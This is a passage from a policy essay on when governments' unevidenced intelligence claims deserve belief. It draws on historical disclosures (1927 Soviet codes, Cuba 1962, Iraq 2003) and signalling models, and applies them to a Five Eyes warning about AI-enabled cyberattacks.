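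In *Experiences 1920-1939*, the British army codebreaker Tiltman describes the loss as he saw it in India, where he worked on Soviet messages to and from Kabul and Tashkent. From late 1924 to the summer of 1928, his section solved one code book after another. Then the Soviets began using the pads, and the section could read hardly anything except one or two kinds of routine message, even though Soviet clerks were allowed to use each pad twice. Tiltman does not connect the change with Baldwin's disclosure in the House of Commons. He also describes several earlier Soviet cipher changes between 1920 and 1923, so Moscow might well have adopted the pads eventually without the disclosure. The disclosure probably brought the loss forward, but it is hard to say by how much.

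Damage of this kind can also stay hidden for years. In March 1927, two months before the raid, the Germans obtained hundreds of old messages that Room 40, the British Admiralty's codebreaking office, had decrypted. NSA's *The Room 40 Compromise* (1960) cites captured German documents showing that the Germans began an urgent effort to strengthen their codes within weeks. The effort produced a more secure version of the Enigma cipher machine and many more one-time pads. German traffic did not change at the time, so anyone watching it for a month or two would have concluded that the release had done no harm.

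Baldwin's disclosure fits the standard argument at every step, and it is hard to see what he gained that justified the loss. The opposition MP John Clynes observed that even some of Baldwin's own side had laughed at the more lurid passages.

### The photographs of Cuba

The American government took a different course in October 1962. According to CIA's *Part III The Aftermath*, officials meeting on 23 October let CIA director John McCone decide whether to release the aerial photographs, and he sent two officers to New York to help Stevenson present the case. McCone therefore had to weigh how much the photographs would help persuade people, while also being responsible for the sources.

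Showing the evidence made a large difference with Hugh Gaitskell, the leader of the British opposition, who had suspected President Kennedy of passing off anti-aircraft missiles as offensive weapons. A CIA officer went through the photographs with him in a private briefing. Gaitskell then admitted that his suspicions were ill-founded and was "visibly shaken", according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the record, October 29*. The same officer wrote the memorandum, so he may have exaggerated the briefing's success. But a bare assurance from Washington would surely have done less to persuade a man who already distrusted what Washington was telling him.

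Releasing the U-2 photographs gave away much less about intelligence methods than releasing decrypted telegrams had in 1927, because the Soviets already knew about the aircraft and what it could do. Harrington thinks this probably made Kennedy's decision easier. The government said nothing in public about Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for the Americans and the British.

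In an interview published by the National Security Archive, Sidney Graybeal, who ran the CIA's missile division, explained what Penkovsky added to the agency's knowledge. From photographs of Soviet test ranges and signals from missiles in flight, the CIA knew what a launch site looked like and how far the missiles could fly. It did not know how long a crew in the field would need to set up, fuel and launch a missile until Penkovsky supplied the manuals. His reports circulated under the code word Ironbark, while details of his identity had a separate code word, Chickadee, and went to very few people. Graybeal did not name him even when briefing the president.

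The government could release the photographs without exposing Penkovsky because the public only needed to know whether the missiles were in Cuba, and the photographs could establish that on their own. Kennedy also needed to know how soon the missiles could fire, but the government did not have to publish that answer. An agency with only one source for its main claim cannot publish evidence from one source to protect another.

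The Soviet Union executed Penkovsky about six months after the crisis, but probably not because of the photographs. While his reports were still coming in, Graybeal and a colleague noticed that they were becoming less useful and warned, correctly, that the Soviets might have found him out.

Even this disclosure did some harm. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, quote two CIA memos from March 1963. In one, the agency's estimates office complained that the Soviets "will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". In the other, the director passed on a damage assessment that found public disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection. The memos concern everything that came out about the crisis, including how analysts had worked and how policymakers had used their findings, so the photographs account for only part of the harm.

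### The disclosure dilemma

The political scientists Carnegie and Carson study what states do with secret knowledge that another state is breaking international rules. They say a state faces a "disclosure dilemma" when sharing such information would help enforce the rules but would also let others adapt in ways that harm the state that disclosed it. In 1978, for example, the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear programme. US officials recognised that publicity would help other countries act against the programme, but they kept quiet.

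There is no dilemma if disclosure would bring little benefit or if nobody would adapt. A government may learn that a satellite is watching its nuclear plant but be unable to afford to move it underground. It may have known about the satellite already, or the secret may be about to come out anyway. But others besides the target can also adapt. In 1986 President Ronald Reagan cited intercepted Libyan messages to justify bombing Libya. Dylan and Maguire note that this may have made Iran suspicious too, because Iran and Libya used the same compromised Swiss cipher machines.

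Intelligence-led statements are a compromise in which governments remove the sensitive details and publish the conclusion. Carnegie and Carson see two weaknesses in this approach. First, the details are often what make the information useful. Peacekeepers who hear only that someone has broken a ceasefire cannot check the claim or look for more evidence. Second, a government that makes an accusation usually has a stake in the outcome, so it needs the details to overcome its audience's suspicion.

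Carnegie and Carson propose that states give their secret evidence in confidence to a trusted third party, typically an international organisation. The organisation's specialists check the evidence, and the organisation publishes its own conclusion without the sensitive parts. This could work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes. In their example, the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a suspected nuclear programme but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the agency's board. Board members who could not see the intelligence could still rely on the agency's assessment of it.

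The organisation must be able to keep secrets and have a reputation for technical, unbiased judgment. It does not have to be leakproof. One official told Carnegie and Carson that member states expected a few countries known for cyber espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems, but the systems still kept the information from nearly everyone else. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, warns that sharing intelligence carries risks for both the organisations and the intelligence agencies, though he considers it critical to verifying arms control agreements.

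The remedy does not solve the problem of selection because, as Carnegie and Carson acknowledge, the state still decides which evidence to hand over. The organisation can vouch only for the evidence it receives.

So even if all the premises of the standard argument hold, a government may not have to publish its judgment without support. It can have a third party check the evidence or look for evidence that is safer to show. The second option has become easier because, as Nilsson (2025) points out in *Intelligence and Strategic Communication*, independent investigators now publish credible findings that can support an intelligence assessment without endangering the agency's sources. The British government used such findings in 2018, when it relied on the investigative group Bellingcat for details of the attempted murder of the defector Sergei Skripal.

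### What differs when the evidence is about AI

Some evidence about AI threats is ordinary intelligence, and the standard argument applies well to it. If an agency learns that a hacking group is using a particular commercial model and publishes the details, the group can open new accounts or switch to a model that it runs on its own computers, where no company keeps a record. CyberScoop lists older commercial models, open-source models, and foreign and black-market suppliers as sources of AI that can exploit security weaknesses, so the group would have many alternatives. The June statement's claim that adversaries already use AI may rest on evidence like this.

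A forecast about what models will soon be able to do is more likely to draw on tests of the models, and the secret may then belong to a company. A developer might let an agency try an unreleased model or see internal test results in confidence. Publishing them could reveal upcoming capabilities to competitors or alarm customers, and the developer, like a human source, would then be less willing to cooperate again. But the agency can ask a developer, unlike a spy, for permission to publish, and the developer may be glad to give it. Anthropic, for example, has published a lot about how good its models are at finding software flaws.

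Governments can also use commercial confidentiality as an excuse to withhold evidence. Carnegie and Carson describe a trade dispute over shipbuilding in which South Korea withheld its firms' input costs, arguing that releasing them would hurt the firms. The European Union could not tell whether South Korea was protecting business secrets or hiding a breach of the rules.

Agencies have some access of this kind. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre did not explain what its access to frontier models involved. It could be anything from running its own tests to using the products with a technician on call. The American and British testing of Fable 5's safeguards is a clearer example.

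A government may also run a classified evaluation to test, for example, whether a model can help design a weapon or attack a copy of a military network. The questions alone would reveal what the government knows or where its defences are weak. Publishing them could also spoil the test, because developers train models on enormous amounts of public text, and a later model might do well because its training data included the answers. These are good reasons to withhold the questions but weaker reasons to withhold the score, which could often be published with a general description of the task. Even a score can be sensitive, though, if it could help an enemy decide which model to steal.

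Some details would help attackers directly, such as an unrepaired software flaw or a reliable way around a model's safeguards. An agency would have to withhold these even if it had found the flaw in its own laboratory and had no access to protect. This reason should weaken once the software's maker has repaired the flaw, but many organisations install repairs late. ASD and its partners warned in June that AI is shortening the time attackers need to exploit a flaw, which makes the period after a repair more dangerous too. An agency can still publish how many flaws a model found, how serious they were and how much human help it needed.

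The order against Anthropic's models shows how these reasons can get mixed up. According to CyberScoop, Amazon's report persuaded the Trump administration to impose the controls. The report came from a company and concerned a way around safeguards, and either fact could have been a reason to keep it private. But if weaker models could already do the same things, as both Anthropic and CyberScoop reported, keeping the capability itself secret protected very little.

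A trusted third party could examine much of this evidence. This would often be easier for AI than for espionage, because AI tests, unlike intercepted phone calls, can be repeated. An independent laboratory could run the agency's evaluation on the same model and publish only whether it got a similar result. Finding a suitable laboratory is harder. A government institute might be neutral between two AI companies, but it would not be a third party when its own government had made the claim. The other Five Eyes agencies would not qualify either, since they signed the same statement.

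### If secrecy is not the reason

The agencies may have had nothing to hide and left the evidence out because they thought it was already public. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee in the US House of Representatives, said the statement underscored what industry leaders had repeatedly told his committee. If the evidence was already public, outsiders should be able to rebuild the agencies' case from published sources, and to a large extent they can. CyberScoop reports that open-source models have run about six to eight months behind those of the biggest AI companies. Anyone who knew what the restricted models could do in June could therefore have predicted, without secret intelligence, that similar abilities would spread within months.

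Citing public evidence would have done no harm, so its absence still needs explaining. The reason may simply be that a short message to busy executives doesn't normally have footnotes. Dylan and Maguire suggest a less innocent possibility. When intelligence agencies publish material that comes almost entirely from open sources, people may ask "is this all there is?" and wonder why they should take it more seriously than a press release.

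Joint authorship could also have reduced the detail in the text. If one agency doubted a claim, or lacked permission to release the evidence for it, the simplest course was to cut the claim. If that happened, the agencies would probably reveal more separately than they did together. New Zealand's agency did so when it mentioned its access to frontier models, but only in one sentence of a press release. The same agencies also sign joint advisories full of technical detail, so having several signatories does not by itself make a document vague.

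Governments may also leave evidence out from habit. J. William Leonard, a former director of the office that oversees the American classification system, whom Dudding cites among the system's critics, said he routinely saw officials classify documents unnecessarily, rarely saw anyone challenge it and never saw anyone punished for it. Officials who expect no penalty for excessive secrecy, and possibly a severe one for revealing too much, will tend to keep things secret. If this is the reason, agencies would withhold harmless and sensitive material alike, and later releases would leave readers puzzled about why the material was withheld. Leonard was describing American documents in general, so his testimony makes over-classification a reasonable suspicion in any particular case but doesn't prove it.

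Finally, the agencies may have had little secret evidence. In that case, their later publications would keep citing companies and news reports, and legislators with security clearances would leave closed briefings knowing little more than newspaper readers. If the agencies were protecting real sources, they would probably show more to a few trusted people, as American officials did with Gaitskell in 1962, and some of those people might say publicly that the evidence had changed their minds. Specific details might also emerge once the sources no longer mattered, but that can take decades. The NSA did not clear Tiltman's account of the Soviet one-time pads for release until May 2018, ninety years after the pads appeared.

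## When a claim without evidence deserves belief

The companies that received the June warning could not wait decades for the evidence behind it, so they had to decide how far to believe the agencies without it. Economists and political scientists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, using simple mathematical models of a speaker who knows something and a listener who has to act. They had salesmen, company managers and national leaders in mind, but much of the reasoning also applies to intelligence agencies.

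### Credibility and Bayes' rule

Credibility is the degree to which an audience has reason to believe a claim because of who makes it. An accurate claim can lack credibility. If a tipster picks the winning horse at random, nobody has reason to follow the next tip. Honesty is not enough either, because an honest agency with poor information deserves little belief. Credibility also differs from trust, which is the audience's own attitude, since people can trust a speaker who has given them no reason to. Some writers use "credible" to describe what an audience believes, whether or not it has good reason to. For example, *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, calls a commitment credible if adversaries believe that the state will keep it.

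Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts a number on credibility. Suppose a company's board thinks there is a 30% chance that some new threat is real, and that the agency would warn of a real threat 90% of the time. The effect of a warning then depends on how often the agency would issue the same warning if the threat were not real. Say it would do so 10% of the time. The chance of a real threat and a warning is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the chance of no threat and a warning is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. Given a warning, the threat is real with probability 0.27 / 0.34, or 79%. A higher rate of false alarms makes the same warning worth less:

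| Chance of a warning if the threat is not real | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 79% |
| 30% | 3 | 56% |
| 90% | 1 | 30% |

The likelihood ratio is the chance of a warning if the threat is real, divided by the chance of one if it is not. It is a convenient measure of credibility because it doesn't depend on what the board believed beforehand. The board multiplies its starting odds by the ratio to get its new odds. With starting odds of 3 to 7 and a ratio of 9, the new odds are 27 to 7, which is 79% again. An agency with a ratio of 1 is equally likely to warn whether or not the threat is real. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls such a signal neutral because it doesn't change any listener's beliefs.

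Two boards can find an agency equally credible and still disagree about the threat because they started with different estimates of its likelihood. A ratio of 9 raises an estimate of 5% to only 32%, but raises one of 60% to 93%. The false-alarm rate is also easy to confuse with the share of warnings that are false. In this example the rate is 10%, but about 21% of warnings are false because the threat is more likely to be unreal than real to begin with.

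An agency that rarely raises false alarms can also reassure people by staying silent. If its false-alarm rate is 10%, its silence lowers the board's belief from 30% to about 5%. If the rate is 90%, its silence doesn't change the board's belief either.

Vague claims tend to have low ratios because they would fit many different states of the world. The June statement's claim that "breaches will occur" would have been just as safe to write if progress in AI had stopped. The forecast of change within months has a higher ratio, but how much higher depends on how often cyber security agencies would sign something similar in years when little was about to change. Outsiders don't know that rate, but it is probably not very low, because people blame a security agency far more for an attack it failed to foresee than for a warning that came to nothing.

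### Why an honest alarm is a coarse one

How often an agency raises false alarms depends partly on what it wants its audience to do. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by sending it and the listener cannot verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that cheap talk can carry information even when speaker and listener want different things, but the speaker in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies.

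In a simple example, the threat is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the agency sees the number. The board picks a response, also a number, and its loss is the square of the gap between the response and the threat. The agency wants a response 0.1 higher than the one that is best for the board, and both sides know this. The agency may have a good reason for this bias, since an attack on one company can spread to its customers, and the board may not count their losses.

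Complete honesty can't last, because if the board believed every number it heard, an agency that saw 0.5 would report 0.6 to get the response it wanted. The board would expect this and stop taking the numbers at face value. In a 2025 lecture on the model, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, the professor gives the example of an adviser who favours military intervention but doesn't admit it, and instead tells the president that this particular conflict is really serious.

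Now suppose the agency uses only two words, "low" for threats below some threshold t and "high" for threats above it. A board that hears "low" does best to respond with the average of the low range, t/2. If it hears "high", it responds with (1 + t)/2. The agency will stick to this use of the words only if, at the threshold itself, it does not care which one it sends. The response it wants there, t + 0.1, must therefore lie exactly halfway between the board's two responses:

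t + 0.1 = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2]

The solution is t = 0.3. The board responds with 0.15 to "low" and 0.65 to "high". An agency that sees a threat of 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. An agency that sees 0.2 wants a response of 0.3. It would like to exaggerate slightly, but saying "high" would bring a response of 0.65, which is far stronger than it wants, so it truthfully says "low".

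The scale has no room for a third word. The same condition applies at every boundary, so each range is longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Two ranges of 0.3 and 0.7 fit. Three would need a total length of at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the scale's length is 1. With two words, the threshold is ½ − 2b, where b is the bias, and it falls to zero when b reaches one quarter. At that bias or above, an agency would call every threat "high", so the board would learn nothing from the word.

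Even with a small bias, the board may end up ignoring the agency. Lecture slides from Columbia University give the general theorem that each game of this kind has an equilibrium (a stable pattern of behaviour) for every number of ranges from one up to some maximum. With one range, the agency always sends the same message and the board ignores it. Neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

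In the two-word case the alarm is honest, but it covers everything from 0.3 to 1, so a board that hears it cannot tell a moderate threat from a catastrophe. It still cuts the board's expected loss by 63%, from 0.083 to 0.031. The coarseness also hurts the agency, whose expected loss is 0.041. If the agency could bind itself to report the exact number, its loss would fall to 0.01 and the board's to zero. Professional standards for analysts, which require a stated probability and bar advocacy, can be seen as an attempt to bind agencies in this way.

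This may be one reason the June statement contains no probabilities. Readers who suspected the agencies of wanting them to spend more on security might have discounted any number, so the agencies lost little by using "urgent" instead. But a government with an obvious stake in the response can still say how likely its claims are, as the British government did when it attached formal wording such as "highly likely" to its releases on Ukraine.

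### Earning credibility and spending it

Agencies also make claims repeatedly, and audiences remember the earlier ones. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an audience that does not know the speaker's motives and must infer them from the speaker's behavior. A speaker becomes credible by consistently supplying accurate and valuable information. In some situations, the speaker then gains by using that credibility to get one falsehood believed.

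How much an accurate warning shows about an agency's honesty depends on whether the agency had something to gain from lying. Suppose a board thinks an agency is equally likely to be a friend, who always tells the truth, or an opportunist, who lies when it has something to gain. If an opportunist would have lied half the time, one accurate warning raises the probability that the agency is a friend to 67%, and five raise it to 97%. But if an opportunist would have had nothing to gain from lying on those five occasions, it would have told the truth too, and the probability should stay at 50%. Years of reliable bulletins about software flaws are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that an agency is telling the truth when a large policy is at stake.

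A speaker's incentive to lie depends on how long it expects to need its reputation. Suppose being believed is worth 1 unit a year. A speaker with a 90% chance each year of still being active the next year has 9 units of future credibility to protect, while one with a 50% chance has only 1. A lie worth 5 units would tempt only the second speaker. By this reasoning, a permanent agency has more to lose than an official about to leave office, although that official may be the one who approves the agency's text.

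Fear of losing their reputation keeps agencies honest only if the audience eventually finds out when a claim was false. The June forecast is so loosely worded that the agencies could probably defend it after almost any outcome, so they put little of their reputation at risk. Vagueness makes a forecast less credible both because the forecast fits more outcomes and because the agencies issuing it have less to fear from being wrong.

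### When to hold missing evidence against the speaker

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the speaker has no evidence to show. In Milgrom's persuasion game, the speaker is a salesman with several pieces of data about a product, which he can conceal but not falsify. Milgrom shows that the buyer should adopt "extreme skepticism" and assume that anything withheld is very unfavourable, and that the salesman then does best to disclose everything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers an intermediate case, in which the speaker can lie but lying carries a penalty.

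To see why, suppose an agency's evidence is equally likely to have a strength of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. If every agency kept quiet, the audience would assume the average, 3, so agencies with a 4 or 5 would gain by publishing their evidence. The average among the silent agencies would then fall to 2, so those with a 3 would publish too. That would lower the average to 1.5, and those with a 2 would publish. This process, which economists call unravelling, leaves only the agencies with the weakest evidence silent, and the audience knows it.

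This reasoning would count heavily against the June statement, and limited space would not excuse the missing evidence. In a variant of Milgrom's model where the buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the weakest of those. A three-page message had room for one or two good facts about AI and hacking.

But Milgrom assumes that the buyer can detect concealment, as if the salesman could prove the statement "I have reported everything I know". Outsiders can't check an intelligence agency this way. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news that would move their company's share price without affecting its earnings. Later economists drew from his work the explanation that investors cannot tell whether a manager has any news. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*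 (2019) states the general result that unravelling fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and the speaker cannot prove a lack of it.

Suppose there is a 75% chance that the agency has evidence, whose strength is anywhere from 0 to 1, and that a threat without evidence is on average as serious as any other, at 0.5. In equilibrium, agencies with evidence weaker than one third hide it, and half of the silent agencies have no evidence. When an agency is silent, the audience should therefore lower its estimate of the threat's seriousness from 0.5 to about 0.33, rather than to zero as it would under Milgrom's assumptions.

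Ignorance is a weaker excuse when the speaker chose it. *Covert learning and disclosure (2023)* models a speaker who secretly decides what to investigate. If the speaker can prove some news that is better than the audience expects, the audience is again fully sceptical and the speaker again discloses fully. An agency that could easily have tested the latest models but had no results to show would deserve some of this suspicion.

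Secrecy about sources is a different excuse, because the agency has evidence but would be harmed by showing it. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) covers both excuses with a single rule. The speaker knows the cost of disclosure, which the audience does not, and discloses only if the evidence, minus that cost, is worth at least as much as silence. A cost that is either zero or infinite gives Dye's case. If the cost is instead fixed at 0.1 and known to everyone, and evidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, speakers with evidence below 0.2 stay silent. At a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody discloses, so silence carries no information.

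Bertomeu and colleagues also tested the idea on managers' earnings forecasts. Many managers had disclosed bad news, which the classical models rule out. The estimated costs were high on average and varied a lot. Nobody has comparable data on intelligence agencies, but their costs probably vary at least as much.

The missing evidence should therefore count against some parts of the June statement more than others. Secret intelligence about adversaries could have been very damaging to reveal, so its absence is little reason for doubt. Test results for commercial models would usually have been less damaging to release, so their absence is more suspicious. The age of the evidence also matters in a field that changes this fast, and the agencies gave no dates for whatever they had seen. In a model with a cost of certification, *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information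 (2026)* finds that speakers with fresh observations certify them, while those with stale ones stay silent.

*Withholding Verifiable Information (2022)* explains that a speaker may also withhold good evidence because the audience has only a few choices. Suppose a threat is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and a board will approve a security budget if it expects a threat of at least 0.6. An agency that proved the exact level would win approval in 40% of cases. If it proved only that the threat was at least 0.2, the board would expect 0.6, the average of the remaining range, and the agency would win approval in 80% of cases without saying anything false. An agency that wants companies to act has no reason to offer more detail than it needs to persuade them.

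### What would make an AI warning costly

A speaker without evidence can still be persuasive by accepting a loss that a bluffer would not. Suppose being believed is worth 10 to an agency that really fears an attack, and 4 to one that merely wants attention. Both would send a signal that meant losing 3, so sending it would not show which kind of agency was speaking. Only the agency that fears an attack would send one that meant losing 6, so that signal would distinguish the two.

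Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways for a leader to incur such costs. Leaders tie their hands when they make a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon, and they sink costs when they pay at once, for example by mobilising troops. In his model leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. Fearon found it puzzling that real leaders sometimes seem to. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds installment costs, which the sender will pay later whatever happens, and reducible costs, which the sender pays now but can recover by following through. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has applied all four to AI. Its examples concern governments and companies that want to show their intentions, but a government could attach the same kinds of cost to a warning:

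| Cost | CSET's examples for AI | A possible version for a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Public commitments to test AI models | A dated forecast, with a promise to publish whether it came true |
| Sunk | Large investments in testing facilities | Replacing the government's own outdated systems before asking companies to |
| Installment | Sustained verification of AI systems | Paying for a public series of tests over several years |
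| Reducible | Investments in more interpretable models | An emergency response service that earns back its cost if attacks come |

A government that gives up a good source to publish evidence shows that it takes the matter seriously, whatever the audience thinks of the evidence.

The June statement has almost none of this. The agencies asked companies to spend money and committed none of their own. The six officials put their names to the text, but they risked little because the forecast would be hard to refute. Such a small risk may not make the statement more credible. For three of the four types of costly signal in Quek's experiments, low-cost signals were no more credible than free ones, and only a high cost raised credibility. For the fourth type, reducible costs, even a low cost helped. The experiments did not test intelligence warnings, and Quek notes that other research on costly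 signals has produced mixed results.

Costly signals also have limits that are particular to this subject. Patell and Guest point out that sums which look large today may seem trivial to a state that has gained enormously from AI, and that a state's intentions can change along with its officials. They are discussing promises of restraint, but the point about officials applies equally to a promise to publish a scorecard in two years. A more basic limit is that proof of sincerity settles most of the question for a threat, which concerns what the sender will do, but not for a warning, which concerns the world. An agency that makes a large sacrifice to issue a warning shows that it believes its forecast, but the forecast may still be wrong, and having committed itself, the agency may even be slower to admit the mistake.

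### What a joint signature adds

Six agencies from five countries signed the June statement. How much more convincing that makes it than a statement from one depends on whether they reached the conclusion separately. Suppose the board that starts at 30% gives each country's warning a likelihood ratio of 3. If the warnings are independent, their ratios multiply to 3⁵ = 243, and the board's belief rises to about 99%. If all five countries are signing one shared assessment, the ratio is still 3 and belief rises only to 56%.

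| Separate assessments among the five countries | Combined ratio | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 56% |
| 2 | 9 | 79% |
| 3 | 27 | 92% |
| 4 | 81 | 97% |
| 5 | 243 | 99% |

The true figure for June is probably near the top of the table. In their statement, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies call their partnership "deep and transparent" and stress that they share threat information. Sharing helps defence, but it means the agencies have likely seen the same reports. They also depend on the same few companies for access to frontier models. Even agencies that do their own analysis can all be wrong for the same reason. If there were no real threat, there might still be a 10% chance of something misleading all of them at once, such as a flawed test that each relied on. In that case the combined ratio could not exceed 10, and the board's belief could not pass 81%, however many agencies signed.

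An agency's signature on a shared assessment is slight evidence for the forecast. Each agency could presumably have refused to sign, so the joint text suggests that none of them thought the forecast absurd. Readers can't tell from it whether any of them would have chosen "years".

The six agencies that signed in June also have overlapping interests, since all of them have reason to want more spending on cyber security. *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games* (Lu, 2017) extends Crawford and Sobel's model to several speakers and finds that information is still only partial, and that listeners do well to consult speakers with small and opposite biases. A board would learn more if a body with the opposite leaning, perhaps a finance ministry worried about the cost to business, agreed with the agencies. It would also learn more if the agencies issued separate statements that it could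 compare, rather than one joint text.

### What the models leave out

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the agency knows the size of the threat exactly, and the only reason to doubt its report is that it wants a stronger response than the board does. Real agencies are often unsure, and honest error may well be a bigger problem than bias on a subject as new as AI hacking. The model also assumes that the board knows the size of the agency's bias. The MIT lecturer mentions that others have studied advisers whose bias is unknown, which is closer to most companies' situation. A company that cannot tell a bias of 0.1 from one of 0.3 does not know whether the agency's warning carries any information.

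The models treat an agency as one person with one aim. In practice, a public statement passes through analysts, lawyers and press officers, and in June it also passed through their counterparts in four other countries. The analysts may be careful while the people who write the headline are not. Most of the models also assume a single listener, but hackers read public warnings too, and an agency may use vaguer words because of them even when it would willingly be precise with a company's board.

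A warning that prevents an attack can look like a false alarm afterwards. The intelligence releases about Ukraine raised the same problem. If a board counts such a warning as a false alarm when it updates by Bayes' rule, it will trust the next warning less than it should.

Most importantly, nobody has the numbers these calculations need. The 90% and the 10% are invented, and no one has measured how often the Five Eyes agencies would warn about AI if there were little to fear. The closest substitute is the record of what governments have claimed before based on secret intelligence, and how often they were right.

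## How past disclosures built and cost credibility

Nobody has listed every public claim that a government has based on secret intelligence, so the success rate of such claims is unknown. People remember the claims that led to wars or scandals and forget the routine ones that came true. The famous cases are still useful for comparing what agencies told their governments with what the governments told the public. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, for instance, inquiries in London and Washington made enough files public for readers to make this comparison.

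### Iraq: the claims and the evidence shown

Britain published its case on Iraq first, on 24 September 2002, in a dossier issued in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), the senior officials who agree Britain's main intelligence assessments for ministers. It was the JIC's first public document. The committee judged that Iraq had continued to produce chemical and biological agents, had sought uranium from Africa, and could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The dossier contained these conclusions and a chapter on the role of intelligence, but very little of the underlying intelligence reporting.

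Officials had tried to write such a paper six months earlier. Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry found in 2016 that the first draft covered Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea, and that the JIC then saw Iraq as the least serious proliferation threat of the four. Foreign Secretary Jack Straw commented that the paper "has to show why there is an exceptional threat from Iraq" and did not quite do so yet. Officials then advised him that the evidence would not convince the public of an imminent threat, and the government postponed publication.

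On 1 October 2002, US intelligence agencies completed a 92-page National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint assessment that Congress had requested before voting on the use of force against Iraq. The agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was pursuing nuclear ones. The government released an unclassified summary of the estimate at about the same time.

Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the United Nations Security Council on 5 February 2003, with CIA director George Tenet seated behind him. He played recordings of Iraqi officers and displayed satellite photographs, along with drawings of lorries that a defector had described as mobile laboratories for biological agents. He called these "facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence".

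Powell's evidence was closer to raw intelligence than anything in the dossier, but unlike Stevenson's 1962 photographs, which showed the missiles themselves, it depended heavily on interpretation. An officer who orders his men to clear out forbidden material before an inspection may be hiding weapons, or he may be making sure none are left. After the war, American military researchers who studied captured Iraqi documents concluded that at least one such order had been an attempt to comply.

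### Where the caveats went

The uncertainty about Iraq's weapons began to disappear in classified assessments. In a 2003 report, *Iraqi weapons of mass destruction intelligence and assessments*, the parliamentary committee that oversees British intelligence called the Joint Intelligence Committee's assessment of 9 September 2002 balanced. But it found that the key judgements, the part a busy minister is most likely to read, did not highlight the gaps in British knowledge. British analysts had also sometimes used worst-case estimates for a good reason, because a government sending troops into battle should prepare for the possibility that the enemy has nerve gas. Later papers tended to repeat those estimates without making clear that they were worst cases.

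More of the uncertainty disappeared on the way to the public:

| Subject | What the agencies judged | What the public read or heard |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's weapons programmes (US) | "We judge that" Iraq has continued them | Iraq has continued them |
| Chemical weapons stocks (US) | The agencies have "little specific information" | No such warning |
| Aluminium tubes that Iraq tried to buy (US) | Experts at two departments reject the nuclear explanation, in five pages of dissent | "All intelligence experts agree" that Iraq wants nuclear weapons, though "some" think the tubes are probably for conventional ones |
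| Chemical and biological production (UK) | Iraq has continued to produce agents | Intelligence has established "beyond doubt" that Iraq has continued to produce weapons |
| Quality of the intelligence (UK) | Limited, according to repeated JIC warnings | "Extensive, detailed and authoritative" |

Prime Minister Tony Blair made the last two public statements, in his foreword to the dossier and in Parliament on the day it was published. An agent is the poison or germ itself, and making it into a weapon takes further work, so Blair claimed more, and with more certainty. The Iraq Inquiry did not question his belief, but concluded that he had deliberately based his wording on it rather than on the JIC's judgments. It also concluded that the JIC should have told him the intelligence did not put the matter beyond doubt.

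Dudding notes that officials had prepared the American summary over the summer, before analysts began work on the estimate it supposedly summarised. So some of the caveats may never have been in the text, and nobody added them when the estimate was finished. That does not excuse the summary, which the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 had misrepresented the estimate's judgments to a public that could not read the original.

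Vague wording also damaged the Iraq dossier's credibility. The Iraq Inquiry criticised the habit of referring only to "weapons of mass destruction" without explaining whether that meant battlefield shells or missiles that could reach another country. The JIC did not explain in the dossier which weapons the 45-minute claim referred to, and some newspapers reported that British bases in Cyprus were at risk.

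Senators could read the full estimate, including the caveats missing from the summary, in a secure room, but few did. The *Washington Post* counted six, while 22 later told *The Hill* that they had read it. Bob Graham and Patrick Leahy read it and voted against authorising force, citing its dissents and reservations. John Kerry had not read it and used the summary to inform his vote in favour. These votes suggest that the caveats mattered, but senators who chose to read the estimate may already have been more sceptical, and some who said they had read it still voted for war.

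### What proved true

Searchers found no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons in Iraq. The American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that the country had lost most of its capability in 1991, although Saddam Hussein had wanted to keep the means to rebuild it. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in March 2005 that American intelligence had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about Iraqi weapons.

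In Britain, Lord Butler assessed the main claims about Iraqi weapons when he launched his review in July 2004. His statement is in the Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'* (2004). He said the aluminium tubes were almost certainly for rockets. The 45-minute report was unclear, and he said the JIC should not have included it in that form. Vehicles found in Iraq did not match the mobile laboratories described in the intelligence, and the laboratory the source had described could not have produced stocks of biological agent. Butler found the claim about African uranium well founded on the intelligence available, but that does not establish that it was true. The US State Department's intelligence bureau had called the claim "highly dubious" before the war.

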